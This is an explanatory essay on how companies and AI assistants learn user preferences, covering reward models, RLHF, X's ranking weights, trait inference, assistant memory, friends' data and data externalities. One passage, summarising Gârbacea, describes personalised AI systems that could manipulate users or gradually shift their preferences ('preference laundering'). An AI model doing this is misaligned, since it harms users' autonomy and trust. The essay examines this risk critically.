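# Should Companies Learn and Act on the Preferences of Users and Their Friends? Control, Error and Governance

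## What it means for a company to learn a person's preferences

Companies that run social media feeds, online shops, streaming services and AI assistants build *learned preference models*, which are statistical models, fitted to data, that predict what a person wants or how much they value each option. The companies use these models to decide which posts, products or answers each user gets. The data may come from the person's own clicks, ratings and conversations, or from people they know. Supporters point out that nobody can look through everything a modern platform holds, so some selection is necessary. Critics object that the practice gives a few firms influence over many people's lives, and that the models are wrong in ways that more data will not fix.

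Facebook's feed is a useful example because Meta publishes part of how it works. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists predictions the software makes about a user, such as how likely they are to open a story in full-screen view or press a "Show more" button. It also lists the signals behind each prediction. These include how many stories the user watched in the past 7 and 28 days, and an "embedding" of the user, which is a list of numbers that sums a person up so that software can compare them with other people. A companion page, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes the next step, in which an AI system selects, ranks and delivers suggested content, some of it from pages and groups the user does not follow.

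Meta learns and acts on preferences in three steps. It collects data (a log of stories watched), infers something from it (the chance of a click) and acts on the inference (one post goes to the top, another never appears). These steps don't always occur together. A phone company that keeps call records for billing collects data without inferring much from it. A polling firm infers what people want but only publishes a report, while a newspaper editor acts on every reader at once with no model of any of them. The predictions described here are all about behaviour. A person may not value the post they open, so a company that ranks by clicks is assuming that they do.

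### Kinds of preference

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, describe an imaginary user, Alice, who watches short videos on YouTube. Alice would like to see more scientific fun facts and fewer video game clips, which she finds too engaging. But she watches the clips when they come up.

Her *revealed preference*, what an observer infers she wants from what she does, is for game clips, but her *stated preference*, what she says she wants when asked, is for science. According to Fortune's *Facebook and the Art of the Click* (2017), many Facebook users showed the same split. They told the company in surveys that they liked news better than frivolous posts, but then clicked almost exclusively on baby photos and funny videos.

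A *reflective preference* is what a person would endorse after thinking it over. It can differ from both their survey answer and their clicks, so a company cannot safely assume that either one is the true preference. Suppose Alice asks for natural science, then comes across a video about human culture and realises that she wants the humanities too. Later, looking at a summary of her viewing, she adds history. Her first request was sincere but incomplete. Barua and colleagues treat reflective preferences as emerging through continued reflection and changing as a person's goals change. If that is right, a company cannot learn them simply by asking, because the answer would be another stated preference.

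A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for someone, and it is the usual way to represent preferences mathematically. Alice's might give 3 to an astronomy clip and −1 to her fifth game clip of the evening. Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so a company that wants to serve her has to either estimate them or use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the company optimises in place of what is really wanted. If the proxy is seconds watched, and Alice watches 55 seconds of the game clip and 40 of the astronomy clip, the game clip ranks first, and her viewing the next evening adds more data that favours the same ranking.

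### Two ways to estimate a reward function

The main techniques for estimating reward functions grew out of a practical difficulty in AI research. In reinforcement learning, a program finds out by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, but somebody has to specify the reward, and people who write one by hand tend to leave things out. A driver trades off speed, comfort and the distance to the car in front without being able to say how many metres a minute is worth. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell proposed in the late 1990s and for which Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms in 2000, runs the problem backwards: it starts from the driver's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible. A machine can then pursue that function, in situations the driver never met. The idea appealed to people worried about AI going wrong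 because the goal comes from human conduct and not from a programmer's guess. But the search needs an assumption about how well people choose. Assume that Alice always picks what is best for her, and the method returns a woman who loves game clips. (There is a proof that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter, however much of it one records.)

The other technique asks people for judgements. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to the goal. After about 900 comparisons the robot could do a backflip, a movement for which it is awkward to write a reward by hand. Developers of chatbots took up the method, usually under the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback". Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, which is a learned preference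 model that scores answers. A common form is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance that an annotator picks A, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Fitting consists of finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The attraction is that people can often recognise a good answer which they could not have written.

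### The case for learning preferences

Without a learned preference model, users usually get a chronological feed, one editor's selection for everyone, or a page of settings, and seldom choose freely from everything. Settings work poorly because few people use them. In a 2019 essay on recommender systems, the software that picks a few items for each user from a large stock, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon observe that Facebook already let people rank particular friends' posts higher, but almost nobody did. Learning from behaviour requires no effort from the user, which explains much of its success.

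Vendrov and Nixon want recommenders to optimise for what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate, rather than for clicks. To show how much might be at stake, they estimate that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on the large platforms, or 100 million person-years every year. A 1% improvement in the quality of that time would then be worth a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% is a guess, and Vendrov expressed "very low confidence" that the figures meant anything. The two also conceded a commenter's objection that the essay had little evidence of harm from existing recommenders. The arithmetic still supports the modest point that small errors in a feed matter when people spend this much time on it.

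A more definite plan came from Christiano (2016), in *Optimizing the news feed*, some months before the backflip. It applies the logic of human feedback to the feed itself:

1. The company surveys users in detail about what their feed should show them, and seeks their considered view, not their reaction in the moment.
2. It trains a model to predict what each user would say, on reflection, about stories that no survey covered.
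3. The feed ranks stories by that prediction. Predicted clicks and advertising revenue drop out of the target.

For Alice, this means that a few answers about game clips and astronomy would govern thousands of videos she has never rated. Companies were already surveying users in 2016. Facebook had a panel of users who judged the quality of their feeds, but it weighed their verdicts against engagement, time on the site and advertising revenue, and engineers adjusted the ranking accordingly. Under Christiano's scheme, the software maximises the users' judgement itself. People disputed from the start whether a company that depends on advertising would ever do this. The Information reported that when Facebook tested a model that demoted posts users would call "bad for the world", people opened Facebook less often.

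Even with a willing company, the scheme has a weakness, because a survey answer is also a proxy for what a person prefers. Alice may tick "more science" because she likes to think she watches it, and a model trained on such answers will learn her self-image very accurately. It may also be hard to predict what someone would conclude after real thought, and the company never gets the true answer to check its prediction against. Still, asking people when they have a minute to think seems a better place to start than measuring how fast they scroll.

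*Compass*, a browser extension for YouTube's short videos, gives some idea of what using such a feed is like. When a user watches several game clips and then dislikes one, the extension offers to record a preference to avoid them. When it is unsure whether a video fits a recorded preference, it asks the user. To change the feed, it simulates the behaviour of someone with the recorded preferences, because YouTube's recommender learns from behaviour. It also inserts and removes videos directly. In a 10-day trial with 15 people, 49.3% of the videos in these feeds were ones the users wanted to see, against 20.3% in a comparison group, and those videos took up 58.7% of watching time, against 21.0%. The comparison group could also record preferences and have their feeds adjusted to match, but they had to remember to do it. They refined their preferences an average of 0.14 times each, compared with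 11.5 times for *Compass* users. The trial was very small, but it suggests that people will say what they want from a feed if they are asked briefly while they watch.

### Individual or averaged preferences

Chatbot developers must decide whose preferences to learn, a question that mostly does not arise with feeds. They have usually pooled the judgements of a few thousand annotators into one reward model and given every user the resulting chatbot. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that this optimises for an average user who may not exist.

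Suppose 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. The formula above then gives directness a lead of about 0.41 points. Although this lead is small, training a chatbot to score highly pushes it to be direct every time, with everyone. The lead would be the same if every annotator chose directness six times in ten, so the pooled score can't show whether annotators disagreed with each other. If people also split 60 to 40 on formality and on length, and the three splits are independent, only about 22% of them are in the majority on all three. Gârbacea adds that the annotators come mainly from English-speaking, Western and educated populations, so the majority preference in the data may not be the majority preference among users.

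The remedy is a separate model for each person, or at least a shared model adjusted for each person. Gârbacea reports gains of 15 to 30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark that tests how well a model matches a particular user's ratings, tags and headlines. Because LaMP measures imitation, these gains don't show that personalisation makes anyone better off.

Gârbacea warns that a system that knows a person's values, biases and emotional weak spots could compose the message most likely to persuade them. It might also gradually shift their preferences towards what is commercially or politically useful, then use those preferences to justify its actions, which Gârbacea calls "preference laundering". It could infer health, politics or sexual orientation from seemingly harmless tastes. It could confine people to views they already hold, or make their present values so comfortable that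 they never revise them. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which style, tone, length and level of expertise may vary freely between users. Responses on value-laden or sensitive topics may vary only with safeguards, including the user's right to see, correct and delete what the system has learned. Factual accuracy and protection from harm stay the same for everyone.

Those boundaries are less firm than they look. Gârbacea considers emphasis safe to personalise, but an answer about a medicine can mislead through its emphasis even if every sentence is true. The paper also describes personalisation as an improvement that leaves nobody worse off, which is hard to reconcile with the risks it lists. It is more convincing when it replies to critics that averaging also shapes people. It cites research that found a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions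 after heavy use of language models. Refusing to personalise would not remove that influence.

### Two objections

The objection from *concentrated influence* is that the small number of firms holding the models can change what very many people see and are likely to do, through decisions those people did not make and have little means to contest. Written testimony to the US Senate Commerce Committee reported a version of this concern, that companies may gain "unreasonable influence" over news delivery or politics through the way they select content. The objection applies even if a firm has done nothing wrong. Someone who wants to rebut it has to show that users can leave, or that rivals, courts or regulators can restrain the firm.

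The objection from *systematic error* is that a company's models can be wrong in the same direction each time, and more data of the same kind does not remove such errors. If a feed's errors about Alice's preferences are random, another thousand clips will make it more accurate. But if its model has a *misspecification*, a wrong assumption built into it, such as that people choose what is best for them, more clips will increase its confidence in a wrong conclusion. To rebut this objection, one has to show that the errors are small or that something outside the model catches them.

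People often complain both that a company's model of them is wrong and that it gives the company power over them, but either complaint can hold without the other. If a company's model of Alice were exactly right, including what she would want after a week's thought, the company would also know what she can't resist at midnight and which arguments win her over. The model's accuracy would make this knowledge more valuable to an advertiser or a political campaign. Vendrov and Nixon, who want better models, admit that a system that can reduce a user's anger can also increase it. Even if the company never abuses the model, Alice still depends on its restraint.

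The same problem can arise without a company. Suppose Alice runs an open-source assistant on her own laptop, and nobody else sees her data or makes money from her evening. If the assistant infers what she wants from what she lingers on, it will still fill that evening with game clips. A million people using private assistants built on the same assumption would each get the same bad service, with no one in charge of it.

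Correcting errors and limiting the company's control require different remedies, which can work against each other. Longer surveys and richer data may correct errors, but they also give the company more control. Dividing control among many parties reduces the company's share, but it does not correct the faulty assumption and may deprive each party of the data needed to find it.

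## How companies infer preferences from a person's own data

A feed logs a person's behaviour, predicts how they will respond to each post and ranks the posts by those predictions. An AI assistant instead keeps notes on what a person has written, infers things about them and adjusts its answers. Companies can also use data from one in the other. Since December 2025, in most countries, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the posts and adverts they see.

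### From logged behaviour to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent blog's AI-assisted reading of the code, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts when a user opens the app. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others from a search for posts that might interest them. A neural network called Phoenix then uses the user's recent actions and a stored embedding of the user to make about sixty predictions for each post. These include how likely the user is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. It keeps 50 posts and shows the user 35 of them.

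The sum looks like this:

score(u, i) = w₁·p₁(u, i) + w₂·p₂(u, i) + … + wₖ·pₖ(u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the post and k is the number of actions. Each p is the predicted probability that u will take a given action on i (or a predicted amount, such as seconds of viewing), and each w is the weight on that action. Many platforms use the same form. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes a leaked TikTok formula that adds up weighted predictions of likes, comments, plays and playing time. The probabilities come from data, but employees choose the weights, guided by experiments, user surveys and their own judgement, so two companies with identical data about a person could show them very different feeds.

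In August 2026 X gave a copied link a weight of 20, a reply 5, a new follow 4, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, as Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reported. A report to the moderators had a weight of −234. Suppose Alice, who wants more astronomy and fewer game clips, opens X, and the candidates include an astronomy thread and a quarrel about a video game. With invented probabilities and only four of the actions, the sums are:

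| Action | Weight | Astronomy: probability | Astronomy: points | Quarrel: probability | Quarrel: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 5% | 0.250 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.4% | 0.080 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Total | | | 0.157 | | 0.193 |

Alice is more than twice as likely to like the astronomy thread as the quarrel, but the quarrel ranks first because she will probably reply to it. A small change in one prediction can also change the order. If the predicted chance of a report were 0.07% instead of 0.05%, the quarrel would score 0.146 and drop to second.

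These weights multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, not counts of what other people have done. People often misread them, and a false claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because the report weight (234) is 468 times the size of the like weight (0.5). Reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a large weight to affect the ranking at all.

When xAI introduced the code in early 2026, it wrote in *x algorithm* that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That may fairly describe the predictions, but X still applies several hand-set rules to the total scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. Before adding up the total, X also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original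 posts by people the user follows who also follow the user.

Removing hand-written features does not make the predictions neutral. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, quotes a researcher who argues that Elon Musk would not need programmers to write his politics into the code, because it would be enough for the model to learn from likes, replies and reposts that anger keeps people on the platform. The code alone can't confirm this. That would require checking what the trained model recommends to a large number of users.

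### What makes a good signal

Milli, Pierson and Garg propose three criteria for deciding how much weight to give a user's action. *Value-faithfulness* is how much more likely people are to take the action on something they value, on reflection, than on something they value less. A like is more value-faithful than a click because people click on good and bad posts alike. *Strategy-robustness* is how hard it is for content creators to attract the action by manipulation. YouTube shifted its emphasis from views to likes and dislikes to discourage misleading titles, which attract views easily. *Noise* is random error in predicting the action, and it tends to be greater for rare actions. Netflix came to rely more on what people watched and less on their ratings because it had far more data on watching.

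The three criteria correspond to parts of a simple model. For each action j, the prediction is

yⱼ = v + bⱼ + ξⱼ + eⱼ

where v is the item's value to the user on reflection, and bⱼ is the user's tendency to take that action on the item for other reasons. The random error is ξⱼ, and eⱼ is whatever the producer adds by manipulation, for example with a clickbait title. The platform sees only the sum. If two producers compete for the top place, the weights that most often put the better item first are proportional to value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the noise. An action that is twice as faithful as another but has four times the variance should get half the weight. So the action that says most about what a person values may still deserve a small weight, if the platform predicts it badly.

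Manipulation does not affect this result because both producers in the model manipulate equally. The better item is as likely to win as before, and only the producers are worse off. This assumes that manipulation never changes an item's value to the user, which is doubtful outside the model. Milli and colleagues cite leaked Facebook documents in which European political parties complained that a change to the algorithm had forced them to be more negative and led them into more extreme positions. If producers respond by making different content, strategy-robustness matters to users too.

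X has been trying to make its reply signal harder to game. Mick, who uses an AI model to read each release of X's code, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X now labels posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, the ranking does not count predicted replies to these posts. Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force because one switch is missing from the public code.

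Milli and colleagues also tested their weights on data about some 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They treated a "love" reaction as one unit of value and valued every other reaction by its correlation with "love". Then they ranked widely viewed links from 2017 in three ways: with their own weights, with weights that ignored noise, and with Facebook's weights at the time, which counted every emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes. The researchers' weights produced the most value by this measure. They also put less misinformation and better-quality websites at the top, although they weren't designed to. The gain in value is partly a matter of definition, since "love" is itself a proxy, and no user saw these rankings. The finding on misinformation is more persuasive because it rests on fact-checkers' verdicts.

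Weights can also change quickly. Mick reported that between August and early December 2026, X changed the weight of a like from 0.5 to 0.708 and that of "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72. Heavy penalties like this can help users. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed one in the platform's 2023 formula because it let people improve their feeds by marking what they did not want. The same analysis praised Twitter for apparently not predicting whether a user would pause over a post, since people pause over trashy content they would never share. X's newer code does include predicted viewing time. In August, each predicted second had a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds counted as much as a like predicted with certainty.

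### From choices to rewards

The ranking formula only predicts what Alice will do. To estimate a reward function from her choices, researchers usually assume that the probability of picking an option rises with the exponential of its reward:

P(a) = e^(β·r(a)) / Σ_b e^(β·r(b))

P(a) is the probability that the person picks option a, r(a) is that option's reward to them, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The denominator sums over every available option b so that the probabilities add up to one. β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. If β is zero, they choose at random, and when β is large, they almost always choose the option with the highest reward.

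Suppose an astronomy clip is worth 2 to Alice, a game clip 1 and closing the app 0. With β at 1, she picks astronomy 67% of the time, the game clip 24% and closing the app 9%. With β at 3, she picks astronomy 95% of the time. Economists call this the multinomial logit model, and Daniel McFadden used it in the 1970s to predict how commuters would travel. AI researchers often call a person who chooses this way "Boltzmann-rational". The earlier formula for chatbot reward models is the case with two options and β set to 1. Programs that predict clicks also commonly use a two-option version, with "click" and "don't click" as the options.

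To infer preferences, a company uses the formula to work back from choices to rewards. If Alice picks game clips twice as often as astronomy clips when both are on offer, then β times the amount by which the reward of game clips exceeds that of astronomy clips must be the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. The model improves on assuming that she always chooses perfectly, because it allows for mistakes. But under the model larger mistakes are rarer, so the company must conclude that she most values whatever she picks most often.

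A company can infer only the product of β and the reward from a person's choices, so it can't distinguish someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from someone with mild preferences who chooses carefully. The model also handles near-duplicates badly, which matters in practice because feeds are full of them. If the feed offers Alice a second, almost identical game clip, the formula (with β at 1) raises the total share of game clips from 24% to 39% and cuts astronomy from 67% to 53%. But if Alice was in the mood for astronomy, the second game clip would hardly matter to her.

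### Inferring traits

Companies can also infer facts that a person never disclosed. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers to predict personal traits. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. Given one gay man and one heterosexual man, it did so 88% of the time, although few of the gay men had liked anything explicitly about being gay. Two years later Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared personality predictions based on likes with people's own answers to a personality questionnaire. The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with those answers, compared with 0.49 for friends' judgements.

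Figures like 88% sound more impressive than they are when a trait is rare, because most of the people a test identifies may not have the trait. If a test correctly classifies 80% of gay men and 80% of heterosexual men, and a company uses it on 1,000 men of whom 50 are gay, it will label 40 of the gay men and 190 of the others as gay. About five in six of the men it labels gay are therefore not. An advertiser may accept that error rate, but a wrong label could be disastrous for a man in a country that punishes homosexuality.

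General-purpose language models can infer personal attributes from ordinary writing, which removed the need to collect likes and train a special model. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess attributes such as location, income and sex. Its top guess matched the labels human readers had assigned about 85% of the time.

Assistants can act on such inferences even if nobody asks them to. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination that were typical of either a US Republican or a US Democrat, without naming a party. They supplied these opinions either through "custom instructions", a text box in which users describe themselves, or through ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. In new chats, they then asked eight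 questions on other subjects. The answers to the supposed Republican mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while those to the supposed Democrat mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. The effect was similar with both methods. Since both users were invented and deliberately stereotyped, the experiment doesn't show how much ChatGPT would tailor its answers to someone with a more ordinary mixture of views.

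### Inferring motives

Motives are harder to infer than traits, but they are more useful to an assistant that acts for someone. A student who asks a chatbot to do her homework may want to learn the subject but have no time. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for inferring such motives from chat logs or screenshots. A language model first writes down plain observations, for example that a user named Amy asked for a more theoretical draft of her paper and then rejected it as "too pretentious". It then groups observations that repeat or contradict each other and proposes a motive for each group. Finally, it repeats this process with the motives from different days. The system inferred that Amy wants to seem theoretically sophisticated but worries about being inaccessible.

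One observation can support several motives, so the method is flexible but uncertain. A person who juggles administrative tasks may be overcommitted if they also keep volunteering for extra work, or procrastinating if they have a pile of unfinished priorities.

Nine people let the software record their screens for at least four days and then rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. Some statements were inferred motives, and others came from an earlier system that mostly reports facts and habits. The motives averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, compared with −0.37 for the earlier system's statements. The motives scored slightly lower on accuracy, at 1.30 against 1.72. That difference was not statistically significant, but a study of nine people could easily miss a real one.

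The ratings also have a weakness that a larger sample would not fix. People tend to accept flattering or general descriptions of themselves. In the 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in a class the same personality sketch, and on average they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. One participant in the study by Zhao and colleagues thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. That may be true, but people also say similar things about horoscopes they like. Zhao and colleagues did not report whether participants would have found another person's motives just as convincing.

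Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the motives helped an assistant choose what to do. They built Dawn, a *personal AI agent*, which is an AI system that acts for one person using information it has or infers about them. Dawn identifies tasks from the person's screen, selects the two most relevant motives for each and proposes actions, which it can carry out in the person's files and calendar. Twelve new participants rated 140 proposed actions on a scale from 1 to 7. Dawn's proposals scored 4.60 for addressing underlying needs, while those of an agent given only the details of the task scored 3.84. Both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This is better evidence than the ratings of the motives themselves, because a description that would fit anyone should not help much in choosing an action for a particular person.

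The system mistakenly inferred that one man's evenings cooking with friends were in harmful tension with his research, and he wondered whether his life was "in disarray because I cook too much". He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad. For another participant, the system had data only from her spring break, so its conclusions fit her holiday better than her usual life.

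### What users can see and change

Memory is now standard in the main assistants. OpenAI's ChatGPT had it first, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude gained versions of it in 2025. According to Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's account of OpenAI's documentation from that year, ChatGPT keeps "saved memories", which are explicit notes about the user, and also draws on insights from past chats. Both are on unless the user switches them off. Users can ask what ChatGPT remembers and delete saved information in conversation or in the settings, but OpenAI's help pages did not explain how the system selects or combines insights from past chats.

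It can also be hard to predict what the system will save, so users who want to know what an assistant has concluded about them have to check. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu repeated their opinions up to ten times and ChatGPT stored nothing. When they discussed abortion with it instead, it saved a long summary of the supposed Democrat's position after eight messages. It then saved "I support DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion) the first time they typed it. It saved nothing from the supposed Republican's eleven messages in favour of gun rights.

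Still, users can read a written memory and correct it. If ChatGPT has noted that Alice loves video games, she can delete the sentence. Zhao and colleagues' method also links each motive to the observations behind it, so a user could see that a conclusion about her working habits came entirely from her spring break. Users can't inspect or edit a feed's picture of them in this way. Meta lists the kinds of signals that Facebook uses and X publishes its weights, but an embedding of Alice has no entry for astronomy that she could correct. She can tap "not interested" on game clips and see whether her feed changes.

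## How friends' data and friends' wishes enter the model

A company can consider Alice's friends in two ways when making decisions about her. It can treat their data as evidence of what she wants, for example by suggesting a film because three of them watched it. It can also give weight to what they want, for example by putting a friend's holiday photos at the top of her feed because he would like a reply. Using friends' data as evidence can mislead the company when Alice's tastes differ from theirs. Giving weight to their wishes can lead the company to show Alice something she does not want even if its model of her is perfect, because it is also trying to satisfy her friends.

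### How much friends' data add

People tend to befriend others like themselves, a pattern sociologists call homophily. Friends also influence each other, live in the same places and follow the same news. One person's behaviour therefore helps predict a friend's, and a company that only wants to predict what Alice will do does not need to know which of these causes is responsible.

Friends' behaviour can help predict a person's own behaviour even when friends don't influence each other. Goel and Goldstein (2014), in *Predicting Individual Behavior with Social Networks*, linked Yahoo users who had exchanged emails or instant messages within a two-month period, creating a network of 132 million people with an average of 11 contacts each. They looked at clicks on ten adverts that Yahoo showed to its users at random, each for a single day. People rarely tell their friends which adverts they have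 clicked, so influence is an unlikely explanation for any similarity. For one film advert, 0.47% of people with a contact who had clicked it also did so, compared with 0.038% of people without such a contact. The link was much weaker for most of the other adverts, and for two of them, people with a contact who had clicked were only about 10% more likely to click. Even the film result had little practical value, because only one user in 2,700 had a contact who clicked.

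Friends' data were more useful for predicting who would join Yahoo's fantasy football league and who would buy something from a national department store. Goel and Goldstein ranked people by how likely they seemed to act, using different information each time, and checked how many of the top 100,000 actually did:

| Information used | Joined the football league | Bought from the store |
|---|---|---|
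| None (average for everyone) | 6% | 52% |
| Age and sex | 19% | 56% |
| Friends' past behaviour | 37% | 62% |
| Age, sex and friends' past behaviour | 49% | 63% |

Friends' data predicted behavior better than age and sex in both cases, and for football, combining them worked far better than using either alone. The gains for the store look small partly because 100,000 people were about a sixth of its customers in the study, but only 1% of the potential football players. But the best predictor of what someone will do is often what they did before. When the researchers used age, sex and whether a person had played the previous year, 82% of the top 100,000 joined, and adding friends' data raised this only to 87%. For the store, once they used each customer's spending in the previous six months, friends' data added almost nothing.

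Friends' data mainly help a company that knows little about the person. This can benefit new users, who can link an address book and get reasonable suggestions on the first day, without weeks of clicking. A platform that already has years of a person's viewing history probably learns little more about their tastes from their friends.

### Predicting a person from their contacts' posts

*Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) seems at first to show that friends' data are worth much more. It uses the public posts of 927 Twitter users and of the 15 people each of them mentioned most, about 31 million posts in all. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell estimated how predictable each user's next word was from earlier text by measuring how often runs of the user's words had already appeared in that text. Frequent, long repeats leave less uncertainty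 about what comes next. The method gives an upper limit on how often any method could guess the next word correctly, without making any guesses itself.

Given a user's own earlier posts, this limit averaged about 53%, which is high for people who each used around 5,000 different words. The posts of eight or nine contacts gave the same limit without any of the user's own. When Bagrow and colleagues extrapolated to an unlimited number of contacts, the limit rose to 60.8% from the contacts' posts alone and to 64% with the user's own posts added. They concluded that a platform could keep about 95% of its potential accuracy about someone who deleted their account, as long as their contacts stayed.

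The comparison with strangers makes that 95% less alarming. When the researchers replaced the real contacts with randomly chosen people, the limit was 51.2%, or 80% of the maximum. Much of what a person writes in English is predictable from what anyone else writes in it. Real contacts raised the limit by 9.6 percentage points, and the user's own posts added another 3.2. Some of the contacts' contribution may also come from the news. When only one contact was used, strangers' posts from the same hours were more informative than posts by somebody else's friend, which suggests that people were often writing about the same events.

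Predicting a person's next word is also a poor substitute for predicting their preferences. Bagrow and colleagues suggest that a company could train a language model on such text and use it to estimate how likely a person is to make a particular statement about a political party. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and a model could predict Alice's phrasing well without being able to predict whether she would rather watch astronomy.

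### People who never joined

When people don't have an account, the company has no posts or purchases of theirs to compare with their friends' data. Beyond guesses based on the whole population, it can learn about them only from others, usually through uploaded address books. If Ben joins a social network and uploads his contacts, the company receives Alice's email address. If forty of her acquaintances do the same, the company also knows who her friends are and can read their profiles.

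Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, tested what a company could infer this way, using data from Friendster, a social network that had since closed. He checked whether members' profiles and contact lists at successive points in the site's growth could have predicted the sexual orientation and relationship status of people who were not members. They could, and the predictions improved as the network grew and as a larger share of members disclosed their contacts. These two effects multiply. If 20 of Alice's 100 acquaintances are members and half of those upload their address books, ten people have given the company her contact details. If membership and the share who upload both double, 40 people have.

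An earlier study of Friendster, *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014), used a similar design. It treated some of the site's users as non-members and discarded everything they had written about themselves. According to Motherboard, the data covered about 3 million usable profiles and 11 million friendships. Techlicious reported that the software predicted non-members' sexual orientation with 60% accuracy, compared with about 5% for random guesses. Such a low baseline suggests that the 60% measures how well the software identified a minority, because guessing "heterosexual" every time would be right far more than 5% of the time. If so, friends' data could still turn a wild guess about a very private matter into a probable one for a few people in every hundred.

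Companies can also infer connections between two people who are both non-members. *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2012) found that members' friendships and their email contacts with non-members were enough to infer a substantial proportion of the relationships among non-members.

None of these studies shows that a company builds such profiles. As Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* reported, Garcia made this point, and Facebook has denied keeping "shadow" profiles of people without accounts. But social networks do hold data that could be used to build them. In 2013 Facebook disclosed a bug that had exposed the phone numbers or email addresses of about 6 million users, some of which came from other people's address books.

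### How one person's data lower the price of another's

Ben's disclosure also gives the company information about Alice, and neither he nor the company has to take that effect into account. Economists call this a *data externality*. Suppose a company represents each person's taste for science videos by a number with a variance of 1 across users, and the correlation between Alice's and Ben's numbers is 0.8. If the company knows nothing about either of them, its expected squared error in guessing Alice's number is 1. If it learns Ben's number exactly, the error falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, a 64% reduction, even though Alice has disclosed nothing.

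Suppose the company offers to buy Alice's data. She would want €10 to give up all her privacy on this subject, and proportionally less to give up part of it. Since Ben hasn't kept quiet, she has only 36% of that privacy left to sell and would accept €3.60 instead of €10.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, built a model of this market in which the data are noisy, so that even Alice's own data remove only half of the uncertainty about her. If v is the value a person puts on complete privacy, someone who sells alone receives v/2. When two people with correlation ρ both sell, each receives

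price = v · (2 − ρ²)² / (2 · (4 − ρ²))

With v at €10 and a correlation ρ of 0.8, the price falls from €5 to €2.75. At a correlation of 0.9, the company can buy both people's data for €4.44 in total, less than it would pay for one person's data alone.

The low price can lead to sales that leave people worse off. Suppose complete information about Alice is worth €5 to the company, half of what her privacy is worth to her. If her tastes were unrelated to Ben's, there would be no sale, because she would ask for €5 and the company would offer at most €2.50. But if their tastes have a correlation of 0.8, the company can buy from both of them at €2.75 each. This gives it about 60% of the possible information about each person, which is worth €2.98 to the company but costs that person €5.95 in lost privacy. After the payments, the company gains about €0.22 per person, while Alice and Ben each lose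 €3.20.

Both users would be better off if they both refused to sell their data. If each could rely on the other to refuse, neither would sell for €2.75, since each would again have €5 worth of privacy to protect. The model assumes that the company gets the outcome it prefers, which may be realistic for a market where millions of users have no way to coordinate. Some reformers therefore want groups of users to bargain over their data together. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse.

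Data externalities can also be positive, however. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, describe a market in which a data company passes people's data both to a seller, who uses them to set prices, and to the other buyers, who use them to find out what they like. The effect of everyone else's data on one person is

externality = ½ · (G_all − G_own) − ⅜ · G_others

G measures how much of the variation in that person's taste a set of data explains, from 0 to 1. G_all uses everybody's data, G_own uses only what the person already knows about their taste, and G_others uses everybody else's data. The first term is what the person gains by learning about their own taste from others, and the second is what they lose by facing a seller who has learned it too.

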